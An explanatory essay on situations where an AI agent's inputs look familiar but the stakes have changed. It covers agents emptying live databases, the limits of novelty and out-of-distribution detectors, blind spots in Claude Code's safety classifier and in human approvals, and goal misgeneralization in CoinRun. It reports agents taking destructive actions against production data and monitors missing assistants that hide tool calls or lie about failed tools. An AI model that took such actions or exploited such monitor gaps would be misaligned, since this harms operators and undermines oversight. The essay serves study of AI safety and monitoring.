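# Situations That Are New in Their Stakes Rather Than in Their Inputs

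## What does it mean for stakes to change while inputs stay the same?

In a stakes shift, the consequences of a system's actions change while the text it receives stays the same, or nearly the same. The system can then do damage on inputs that look ordinary, because its actions have started to reach live databases, real money or real people. Machine-learning systems also often fail on data unlike the data they learned from, so engineers have built detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs.

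Suppose an AI agent manages a company's data in Valkey, a store that keeps records in memory for speed. Database 0 holds the live customer records, and database 1 holds a practice copy, which developers call staging. A developer writes that staging looks corrupted and asks for a complete reset. The agent issues FLUSHDB, a one-word command that empties whichever database the connection is using. The request, the command and the store's short confirmation are the same whether the agent deletes the practice copy, which nobody minds losing, or the customers' records.

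Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, saw this happen repeatedly on test systems. They gave cleanup jobs and other database work to agents running on four small open-weight models. With Valkey in its default configuration, protected records were permanently lost in 57 of 432 trials, 23 of them because of a FLUSHDB meant for staging. Every new Valkey connection starts in database 0, where the researchers had put the production data, and the agents had not switched databases before running the command. The researchers chose that layout and the models were small, so the rate does not carry over to commercial agents, but the mechanism does. When the team scripted the equivalent mistake on three other database engines, neither tighter permissions nor two filters for dangerous commands prevented it, because the statement was an ordinary one that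 the agent's account was allowed to run.

Here, a model is a trained program that reads text and produces a continuation. An agent is a model that acts over many steps through tools, such as a command line, a browser or a payment account. The training distribution is the range of material the model learned from and how often each kind occurred. The input is everything the model can read at the moment of decision. For an agent, this includes much more than the user's request. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, also count descriptions of the available tools and feedback from the environment. Stakes are how much harm or benefit an action would cause in the world, and whether anyone can undo it.

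### Notation

The input is x and the action is a. A hidden condition z determines whether the action affects anything that matters. In the Valkey example, z is either "practice" or "live". The harm, H(a, z), depends on both the action and this condition. FLUSHDB does no harm when z is "practice" and a great deal when z is "live", whereas counting the rows in a table is harmless either way.

The model chooses its action with probability π(a | x). There is no z in that expression, so any influence of z on the action has to come through x. The expected harm of a decision is

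expected harm = Σ P(x) · π(a | x) · P(z | x) · H(a, z),

with the sum running over all inputs, actions and conditions. Some invented numbers show how the terms behave. Suppose a certain request leads the agent to issue the delete command one time in fifty, and losing the live records would cost $100,000. While every connection leads to a practice copy, the expected harm is zero. If one connection in ten leads to the live database, it is 0.02 × 0.1 × $100,000, or $200 per request. If all of them do, it is $2,000. The requests have not changed and neither has the agent.

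"Distribution shift" usually means a change in P(x), the frequency with which different inputs appear. This section is about a change in P(z | x), the probability that a given input has real consequences.

One of two related standard terms is covariate shift, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the rule connecting inputs to correct answers stays the same. Its example is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

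Researchers use the term "concept drift" in more than one way. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, apply it to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for detecting drift, reserves it for a change in P(y | x), the probability of label y given input x, whether or not P(x) also changes. The closest concept to a stakes shift is what Webb and colleagues call pure class drift, in which P(y | x) changes and P(x) does not. They imagine a factory that makes two products in equal numbers, each with a 10% defect rate. The factory then halves the defect rate of one product. The mix of products stays the same, so an observer who looks only at the mix would not detect the improvement.

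The definition of concept drift fits here if z replaces y, but there is a practical difference. In concept drift, the model predicts y, so wrong predictions eventually show up in the error rate, which an operator can watch. Nobody asks the agent to predict z. It resets the database competently in both cases, so measures of task success need not fall.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, use almost the same split. They separate the part of a shift that a language model can pick up from the text from the part that lies in variables it cannot observe, and they argue that established corrections handle only the observable part. Their framework assumes that, given both the text and the missing variables, the model's expected loss is the same before and after the shift. Something similar holds for stakes. Deleting live customer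 records was always harmful, so H(a, z) is the same function throughout, but the agent's frequency of working on live records has changed. To someone who could see both x and z, that would be an ordinary covariate shift. Lin and colleagues derive a bound on the error that unseen variables can introduce, but it depends on how strong those variables are, which the observed data do not determine. An analyst has to choose a plausible range for that strength by comparison with observable variables.

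Liu and colleagues borrow an explanation from robotics for why systems that work in a simulator fail outside it. They sort the causes into gaps in observation, action, transition (how the environment responds) and reward. A change in stakes can leave the observations the same, and it is mostly a gap in reward. The closest example on their list is a tool with a hidden usage fee, but the comparison is loose because they define the gap as a difference in measured performance, and FLUSHDB performs equally well on both databases.

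### Familiar inputs and high stakes

The textbook chapter *Deploying AI* calls stakes low when errors have no severe consequences, as in a game, and high when people or the environment can come to harm or when each decision uses up a lot of resources. This definition doesn't mention how familiar the inputs are, and both familiar and unfamiliar inputs occur at either level of stakes.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
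|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A routine request to reset staging, on a connection to the practice copy | The same request, on a connection to the live customer records |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A game-playing program reaches a position unlike any in its training games | A self-driving car meets an object on the road that its training data never contained |

A detector of unfamiliar inputs separates cases by their row in the table. It should flag the object on the road, but it will also flag the odd game position, where a warning is of little use. It can't distinguish the two database sessions. *Deploying AI* warns that many learning algorithms assume deployed cases will resemble training cases, and that someone needs to verify this. In the upper right cell, a check on x would find no violation of that assumption.

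### Three cases

How much an outsider could learn about z by reading x varies a good deal, and the argument about detectors turns on it.

Sometimes nothing in the input shows that the stakes have changed. Suppose an engineer switches a familiar address from a practice database to the live one overnight, and the table names, sample rows and confirmations all stay the same. If x is the input, then P(x | practice) = P(x | live), so a model or detector that sees only x can do no better than rely on how common live systems are.

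Sometimes the inputs in practice and in real use differ only slightly. The practice records might be a little too regular, or the system clock might show a date later than any that occurred in testing. Because the two sets of inputs overlap heavily, a reader sensitive enough to learn something from the differences would probably also flag many harmless sessions.

Sometimes the model disregards a plain trace of the stakes, such as a server name that contains "prod" or a person's written statement that the system is live. The Valkey losses are at least partly an example, because Kaya and colleagues had told each agent which database was for production and which was for staging. Fortune (2025) described a starker case, in which an agent built by the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live company database during a declared freeze on changes.

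Strictly speaking, only the case where the input contains no trace of z is purely a change in P(z | x). If a server's name fully determines z, then P(z | x) was always zero or one for inputs containing that name, and moving the agent to live systems only makes such inputs more common, which is formally covariate shift. This case still belongs with the other two because the difference may be four characters in a session of many thousands, everything around them is familiar, and the model behaves as it did before.

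A single session can also move from one case to another, because x grows with every tool output. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, investigated hacking exercises in which Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts were therefore misleading about z, and evidence that the systems were real built up only as Claude worked.

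### What counts as input

So far, x has meant the input available to the model. A detector may use a different input, so a trace that is clear in one can be missing from the other.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a deliberate gap of this sort. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and a separate classifier allows or blocks its riskier actions. One danger the designers considered was that the agent might honestly mistake a shared resource for a test one. Yet the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The designers removed tool outputs because hostile instructions tend to arrive through them. They accept that if the user never named a particular job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the job's name in a query result or made it up. So when only a tool output shows that a database is live, the agent has clear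 evidence of this that the classifier never receives.

One remedy is to give the detector more facts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the classifier now checks whether a code upload is going to a public or a private repository, since the same upload can be routine in one and a leak in the other. The classifier also receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work. Each addition moves part of z into the detector's x. Network records can also supply missing facts. In its first report on the hacking exercises, Anthropic wrote that closer review of transcripts or network logs could have helped. A log of outside connections would have shown that the model could reach the open internet, regardless of what the prompt had told it.

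A model can also lose information that a text contains because, as Lin and colleagues point out, it works on a numerical representation that inevitably drops some of it. If a detector scores a compressed summary of a long session, the server's name may be missing from that summary, though a person reading the transcript would spot it at once.

### How stakes rise without announcement

The simplest way for stakes to change while inputs stay the same is to switch from practice tools to live ones, and changing one connection setting is enough to do this. In other cases, z has more than two possible values.

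The stakes can change when an action starts to cost money. Two tools may do the same job and have similar descriptions, but only one charges for each use. Liu and colleagues want to build this situation into tests by using hidden fees.

Whether anyone can reverse an action often depends on parts of the system that the agent never reads about. Kaya and colleagues ran one short script on four database engines: begin a transaction, drop the orders table, roll the transaction back. On PostgreSQL and SQLite, the table returns. MySQL and MariaDB commit the transaction before dropping the table, so the rollback does not bring it back. Cassandra, another engine in their study, takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. With the default setup, agents destroyed protected records in 62 of 432 Cassandra trials, and the researchers recovered all of them. ClickHouse lets users restore a dropped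 table within 480 seconds by default, so the harm depends on how soon somebody notices, which is not yet determined when the agent acts.

Scale changes the stakes of many decisions taken together. *Deploying AI* gives the example of strange objects on the road. Any one car is very unlikely to encounter a particular object, but among millions of cars, at least one is almost certain to. If a mishap has a one-in-a-million chance on each trip, independently of other trips, the chance of at least one is about 63 percent over a million trips and above 99 percent over five million. The camera images from a single trip don't show how many other cars are running the same software.

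Stakes can also rise when people review a system's output less carefully, even if its inputs stay the same. According to *Deploying AI*, a diagnostic program has low stakes when it reminds doctors of possibilities they might have forgotten, but high stakes once people rely on it. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, and it hired 1,053 testers to see how closely people check them. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. They had no code of their own to lose in the test environment, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Even so, the agent receives the same approval text whether the person studied the command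 or clicked through it.

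## What can a novelty detector see, and what is it bound to miss?

A novelty detector takes an input x and returns a number, s(x), which should be larger the less x resembles familiar data. It raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold. Like the agent, the detector has access to z, the hidden condition behind the stakes, only through x. Some scores work much better than others, but the same limit, which follows from elementary probability, applies to all of them.

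### How detectors score an input

One of the simplest scores is a classifier's own confidence. For each input, a classifier computes one probability per label, using a function called softmax that makes the probabilities add up to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed treating an input as suspicious when the largest of these probabilities is low:

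s(x) = −max_c p(c | x),

where c runs over the labels. If the classifier labels a photograph "cat" with probability 0.98, the score is −0.98. If its best guess has a probability of only 0.40, the score is −0.40, which is higher and so more suspicious. Confidence can be badly misplaced, though. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91 percent.

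Other scores look inside the network, which turns each input into a long list of numbers, f(x), called features. To use the Mahalanobis distance, an engineer collects the features of the training inputs and computes a mean μ_c for each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

s(x) = min_c √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)].

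With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the nearest mean. With many features, Σ⁻¹ gives extra weight to deviations in directions where the training data hardly vary. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which describes a safety filter for software that runs on language models, applies the formula with two classes, safe and unsafe prompts. A prompt far from both counts as unfamiliar.

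An ensemble is a group of models that engineers train separately for the same task. The models should agree on inputs like their training data and may diverge elsewhere, so their disagreement can serve as a score. One measure of it is the variance,

s(x) = (1/k) Σ_i (p_i(x) − p̄(x))²,

where p_i(x) is the prediction of model i and p̄(x) is the average over all k models. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, used the maximum instead. They trained five classifiers to rate how likely a conversation was to be unsafe, and took the highest of the five ratings.

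One-class methods need only normal examples. A well-known one is Deep SVDD, which *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) summarizes. It trains a network φ to place the n normal examples as close as possible to a fixed point c, by minimizing

(1/n) Σ_i ‖φ(x_i) − c‖².

A new input's score is then its own squared distance from that point, ‖φ(x) − c‖².

Finally, a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, so it can measure how surprising a whole text is. The likelihood score is the average surprise over the L tokens:

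s(x) = −(1/L) Σ_l log p(x_l | x_1, …, x_{l−1}).

*AP-OOD* (2026) gives a version of this formula for generated text and adds that detection methods made for natural language remain underexplored. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) discusses image models whose likelihoods did not reliably separate training data from outside images, because the outside images sometimes had the higher likelihood. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a different coin. The 2019 paper's remedy was to check whether an input's likelihood is close to the usual value for training data, so that an unusually high likelihood also counts as strange.

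### From a score to an alarm

An engineer chooses a threshold t by scoring familiar, harmless inputs that were not used in training. Feng and colleagues, whose inputs were conversations, set t so that 1 percent of these scored above it. That share is the false alarm rate, and the detection rate is the share of the cases of interest that score above t. Lowering t raises both rates.

Researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots a detector's detection rate against its false alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case of interest scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a score that carries no information and 1 for a perfect score. Because it averages over all thresholds, it can be fairly high even for a detector that catches very little at acceptable false alarm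 rates.

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel used the confidence of a classifier of everyday objects to separate its usual photographs from pictures of scenes, and got an AUROC of 0.95. When they used the confidence of a grammar tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to separate newspaper text from weblogs, they got only 0.61, which they attributed to the similar style of the two.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the problem is more basic than weak scores. A classifier learns whatever helps it separate its own labels and may discard everything else. They trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped so heavily that the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, although the photographs contained enough information for a person to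 tell the two apart easily. Confidence scores fail for a related reason. They measure uncertainty about which known label applies, and a classifier can label a dog as a cat with high confidence.

### Results on language models

Recent tests on language models have had mixed results. Feng and colleagues withheld seven kinds of misconduct from the training of a guard model, a classifier that judges whether a conversation is safe. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, the model caught 39 percent of the withheld misconduct on average. Adding a Mahalanobis score raised this to 45 percent, and adding a likelihood score as well raised it to 46 percent. The gain is worthwhile because, with these novelty scores, a small guard model matched or beat one twenty times its size. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one because its members gave nearly the same answers.

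The averages hide low detection rates in the cases that most concern an agent's operator. With both novelty scores added, the monitor caught 90 percent of conversations in which an assistant tried to control the user, but under 1 percent of those in which it lied about a missing or failed tool and about 2 percent of those in which it hid its tool calls. Feng and colleagues found that likelihood works when many tokens in a conversation are unusual, but averaging across tokens dilutes the signal when only a few are.

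Averaging surprise over a whole session dilutes the effect of a few unusual tokens. If a 5,000-token session has an average surprise of 2.0, increasing the surprise of four tokens in a server's name from 2 to 10 each raises the average only to 2.0064. No practical threshold separates those two averages, even if the four tokens prove that the server is live.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest positive results. It treats all harmful prompts as departures from normal use, and its system learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. The system converts each text into vectors with three embedding models, measures where the text lies relative to its nearest neighbors, and passes the result to a one-class or density method. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive language, it could catch 95 percent of the offensive texts while flagging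 2 percent of the safe ones, whereas the best competing method flagged 75 percent of the safe ones. But the harmful texts came from separate benchmark collections and the safe ones from the system's own corpus, so some of the separation may reflect differences in source and style rather than harm.

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, shows how much message length can inflate a novelty score's measured performance. One score separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. The score had mostly been measuring length. Other scores held up better under the same check, so the result is a reason to be careful with evaluations, not to reject every method.

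Reading a model's internal activations does not reliably help either. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares ways of spotting failed agent runs on airline and retail tasks. An anomaly score from the activations reached 0.842 and a plain text baseline reached 0.857, but the order reversed on regenerated runs, so neither has a clear advantage.

For a cleaner test, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. Some of their detectors learned only from examples of correct behavior, while others also used the test examples, without labels. The best detector, which used the test examples, averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on one model and 0.791 on another, and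 no detector worked across all models and tasks. Detection was easier on most tasks in an earlier version with one name per behavior, apparently because the detectors were picking up the name itself. The researchers conclude that such methods may suit low-stakes uses but need further advances before high-stakes ones.

### A limit on every detector

Better engineering could improve all these figures, but an obstacle related to the inputs would remain. A short proof shows what it is.

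Let A be the set of inputs on which a detector raises its alarm. For example, if the detector uses a score s with threshold t, A contains every x with s(x) > t. The false alarm rate on practice sessions is F = P(x in A | practice), and the detection rate on live sessions is D = P(x in A | live). If inputs have the same distribution in both conditions, D = F for any A. A detector that flags 5 percent of practice sessions then flags 5 percent of live ones, which is no better than flagging 5 percent of sessions at random.

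Making the detector's choices random does not help, because a random detector is a mixture of fixed ones. Letting it read the agent's activations does not help either, because the model computes them from x. A larger model or more training data would also not help, since the proof holds even if the designer knows both distributions perfectly.

When the distributions differ a little, the useful quantity is the total variation distance, which Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, defines as

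TV = sup_A |P(x in A | live) − P(x in A | practice)|.

This is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two conditions give to the same event. The alarm is one such event, so its gap cannot be larger than the largest:

D − F ≤ TV.

Srivastava also proves that if live and practice are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guess from x is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2. The guess is therefore no better than chance at TV = 0 and always right at TV = 1.

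The bound carries over to the AUROC. At a false alarm rate of F, the detection rate is at most F + TV, and never more than 1. The area under that line is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

Researchers know this inequality mainly from the debate over detecting machine-written text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used it to argue that detection gets harder as models imitate people more closely. A detector can reach an AUROC of 0.9 only if the distance between the two kinds of input is at least 0.55, which means they must be very different.

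Now suppose that a log line appears in 3 percent of tool outputs from live systems and 1 percent of outputs from practice systems, and that the outputs are otherwise alike. The appearance of the line is the event whose probability differs most between the two, so TV = 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, a detector that reads one output can therefore catch at most 7 percent of live cases. The best rule catches 6.9 percent, by flagging every output with the line and about 4 percent of the others at random.

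Live cases may also be rare. If 100 outputs in 100,000 come from live systems, the detector catches at best 7 of them and raises about 5,000 false alarms. Flagging at random at the same rate would catch 5. An operator could flag only cases with the log line, which would reduce the false alarms to about 1,000 but catch only 3 live cases. The AUROC for this problem cannot exceed 0.52.

The three earlier cases correspond to different distances. If x contains no trace of the stakes, the distance is zero and the detector does no better than chance. If x contains a faint trace, like the log line, the distance is small. If the server's name always reveals whether it is live, the distance is 1 and the bound doesn't limit the detector's performance, so any miss is due to the score, as in the dilution example.

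### Gathering evidence over a session

The log-line detector looked at a single output. An agent's session may contain hundreds, and small differences add up.

In a session of 200 outputs, each containing the line independently of the others, the line appears six times on average if the session is live and twice if it is practice. An alarm that goes off at four or more appearances catches about 85 percent of live sessions and flags about 14 percent of practice sessions. No other rule gives a larger gap between these two rates, because four is the lowest count that is more likely in a live session than in a practice one. The distance between whole sessions is therefore 0.71, compared with 0.02 between single outputs.

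A 14 percent false alarm rate is still too high when live sessions are rare, but the threshold can now be made stricter. Setting the alarm at eight or more lines catches about 25 percent of live sessions and flags about 0.1 percent of practice sessions. Among 100,000 sessions of which 100 are live, that is roughly 25 catches and 100 false alarms, which a small team could check in full.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) counters the impossibility argument by showing that, if two sources differ at all, the total variation distance between them approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. Srivastava's bound limits this growth. Over m independent samples, the distance is at most 1 − (1 − TV)^m, where TV is the distance for a single sample. If TV is zero, the distance stays at zero for any m, so more samples don't help when live and practice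 sessions have exactly the same distribution.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had language models sort texts into fixed categories, then changed how common the categories were, making some news topics up to 100 times as frequent as others. Each article still looked ordinary, and detectors that used confidence or embeddings missed the change. A test that compared the mix of predicted labels in a window of 50 articles with the usual mix caught 95 to 99 percent of such shifts, with a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent. The test works because P(x) has changed, though the change shows up only in aggregate. If an engineer sends the same mix of requests to a live database, the mix of labels stays the same and the test can't detect the difference.

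The calculation for 200 outputs assumed independence, but steps in an agent's session are seldom independent. A configuration setting might decide at the start whether the line appears in every output or in none. Then 200 outputs contain only as much information as one, and the distance is back to 0.02. In a milder case, the outputs might come in ten blocks of 20, with the line in all or none of each block. The best rule is to raise an alarm if any block has the line, which catches 26 percent of live sessions and flags 10 percent of practice ones. The agent also adds dependence, because each command it chooses depends on earlier outputs and determines what it sees next. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites results showing that evidence can still accumulate when samples are not independent, so dependence slows detection but does not necessarily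 prevent it.

Timing is also a problem. At a rate of 3 percent, a live session takes about 133 outputs on average to produce its fourth log line, but an agent can empty a database with its third command.

### Learning from familiar data alone

The counting rule has another advantage over novelty detectors because somebody knew which line to count. A detector trained only on practice sessions has to flag anything unusual. If it tracked 1,000 independent kinds of log line, each with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, about 63 percent of practice sessions would set off at least one alarm.

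Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied this handicap in general. In their setting, a detector learns from familiar data only and then meets a mixture in which an unknown share w is unfamiliar. They call detection learnable over a range of possible situations if one training procedure, given enough data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error in every one of them. A necessary condition is

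min R_w = (1 − w) · min R_in + w · min R_out,

where R_in is the error on familiar inputs, R_out the error on unfamiliar ones and R_w the error on the mixture, and each minimum is over the rules available to the detector.

This condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. The right-hand side can be zero, because a rule that never raises an alarm makes no mistakes on familiar inputs and a rule that always raises one makes none on unfamiliar inputs. But if the same input can come from either source, every rule makes mistakes on the mixture for some w, so the left-hand side is positive. The best compromise depends on how common the unfamiliar inputs are and where they fall, and a detector can't learn either from familiar data. So no useful set of rules makes detection learnable in all possible situations.

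Fang and colleagues prove that even without the overlap, detection can be unlearnable if the set of rules has limited flexibility, in a standard technical sense, and there is no finite cap on how many inputs a rule may accept as familiar. They also prove that when there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable if and only if, for each of them, a single rule can be nearly optimal on the familiar data and on every admissible kind of unfamiliar data at once. They regard images that clearly differ from the training images in both subject and style as a favorable case. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the paper, adds similar impossibility results for the AUROC.

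Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*. They show that detection is learnable when a minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, provided that some situations can require far more examples than others. They also confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough.

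These learnability theorems address whether training can bring a detector close to the best possible rule, while the total variation bound limits how good that rule can be. Suppose live and practice inputs have identical distributions, and the designer knows that live ones are rare. The rule with the fewest errors is then never to raise an alarm, which is trivial to learn but detects no live inputs.

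Both results suggest that a novelty detector would miss a stakes shift. The favorable cases in the theory involve inputs that differ clearly from familiar ones, but the request to reset staging has the same text whichever database it would affect.

### Noticing, inferring and acting

An alarm about unusual inputs is useful here only if it leads somebody to work out the stakes and then act differently. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the next.

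Noticing that x is unusual requires only a model of familiar inputs. Inferring z requires a comparison, which Bayes' rule expresses in terms of odds:

P(live | x) / P(practice | x) = [P(live) / P(practice)] × [P(x | live) / P(x | practice)].

The last ratio determines how far an input shifts the odds, and it can be large even when the input is not unusual. If an agent's training records contain many server names with "prod" in them, another such name would barely change a novelty score, yet it might settle whether the server is live. Conversely, a request in a language absent from the detector's training data can be extremely unusual but equally likely in both conditions, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Even the log line, with a ratio of 3, only moves the odds from 1:999 to 1:333.

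In Saghir's experiments on real text, noticing and inferring gave different results. A simple classifier trained on labeled examples used nine features of a language model's internal processing to separate hateful posts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.644. A novelty score computed from the same features got 0.444, below chance, so hateful posts tended to look more normal than ordinary ones. The hateful posts had a different center but were packed more tightly around it, and many ended up closer to the reference point. The features held some information about which posts were hateful, but measuring distance from the familiar was the wrong way to extract it. A detector trained to predict the stakes themselves would at least have the right target, though it would still be subject to the bound.

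The agent's policy, π(a | x), or whatever system receives the alarm, has to act on the inference. Kaya and colleagues had told their agents which Valkey database was for production, so the agents didn't need to infer this, but they still emptied that database. Even a perfect estimate of z doesn't help if the command runs before anyone reads the estimate, or if the agent has the estimate and carries on.

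### Why harmless novelty floods the alarm

A novelty detector calibrated to a 1 percent false alarm rate has that rate only on the familiar inputs its designer used to set the threshold, and real users keep sending new ones. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) treats the drift of ordinary prompts after a model's release as a normal part of deployment, and studies its effects with 81 models trained on a total of 4.68 million prompts.

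Feng and colleagues tested their monitors on one kind of harmless novelty, safe conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With the Mahalanobis score added, the monitor flagged 98.4 percent, at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of familiar safe conversations. If 5 percent of a service's harmless conversations were new in this way, the combined monitor would raise nearly 5,900 false alarms per 100,000 harmless conversations, about 4,900 of them from the new traffic.

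Raising the threshold would reduce these alarms, but it would also discard any weak evidence in the score that a session involves a live system. The score ranks inputs by strangeness, so an otherwise routine session with a faint sign of real stakes will usually rank below a harmless conversation in a new language. A reviewer who starts at the top of the list will usually read the harmless conversation first and may never reach the live session.

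When Feng and colleagues added just 20 Swahili conversations to the data that define normal, the share of the Swahili set that the monitor flagged fell from 98.4 percent to 7.6 percent, and the monitor caught as much misconduct as before. This remedy works well for inputs that are harmless wherever they occur, but it has a drawback for inputs whose harm depends on z. Once an operator has reviewed an unusual cleanup job on a practice database and added it to the normal data, the same job on the live database will look normal too.

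## What do goal misgeneralization experiments show about familiar-looking inputs?

It is often hard to say exactly how a live session differs from a practice one. The comparison is easier in video games, because a researcher can move a single object and leave everything else unchanged. Several groups have done this with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error from a numerical reward.

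Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In an ordinary breakdown, the agent loses its skills. For example, it may get stuck when someone turns its camera image upside down, and an observer can see that something is wrong. An agent with the wrong goal still acts competently, so it looks fine until it arrives in the wrong place.

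### The CoinRun experiment

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level, jumps over obstacles and dodges monsters. Its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

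Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in *CoinRun*. Over 50,000 test levels, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent. A policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 percent, because the coin often lies on the way. The researchers think the trained agent's small lead may come entirely from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

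Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and added a control in which the coin was invisible. The agent's average reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had been hitting the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than agents that couldn't see it would have, so they may have kept a slight tendency to move toward it.

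To find out what the agents had learned instead, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going, so "move right" describes its behavior better than "go to the wall". The agent's critic, a component that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates at the wall, and these were about the same with or without a coin in the picture.

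When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random position in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much better at going to it. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere in the level.

### A partner that leads the wrong way

In CoinRun, the agent merely misses a reward. Shah and colleagues also describe a case in which the same behavior goes from gaining reward to losing it. An agent in a 3D world has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one, and it can observe its past reward. During training, a partner sometimes accompanied the agent and always visited the spheres in the right order, so the agent learned to follow. Whether following is a good strategy depends on the partner's reliability,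 which never varied in training.

The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it, collected repeated penalties, and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random. The agent came from a separate project on learning by imitation, and nobody had designed it to fail this way.

Because the correct order is random, nothing in the agent's input distinguishes a bad partner from a good one until the partner reaches its first wrong sphere. After that, the penalty is clearly visible, but the agent disregards it. In the ideal run that Shah and colleagues describe, the agent also follows the bad partner at first, and starts exploring for itself only after it receives a penalty.

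Shah and colleagues point out that training always leaves many conditions fixed. They imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic. It learns to book restaurants for a user who just wanted to see friends, and it keeps booking them once the pandemic starts. An agent trained only on practice systems has another fixed condition, which is that nothing it touches is real.

### Language models since then

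Both experiments are several years old and used agents that learned one task from reward. There is less evidence about language models. Shah and colleagues included one example, in which they prompted a model called Gopher with ten sample dialogues. In each dialogue, a computer requests the value of each unknown in an expression such as x + y − 3 from the user and then evaluates the expression. Every expression had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it produced pointless questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. Because the dialogues were only a prompt, the example shows how easily a model can pick up the wrong rule from a few cases, but not what goals Gopher acquired in its full training.

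In the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports knowing of no systematic study of goal misgeneralization in language models. One obstacle is that developers rarely publish the text they train on, so outsiders can't easily tell what is new to a model. A situation may also be new relative to a model's fine-tuning but familiar from its earlier training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still illustrates goal misgeneralization with the moved coin.

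*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if training does not distinguish between two substantially different goals, the resulting agent may pursue the wrong one in new situations. The theorem does not show how often this happens.

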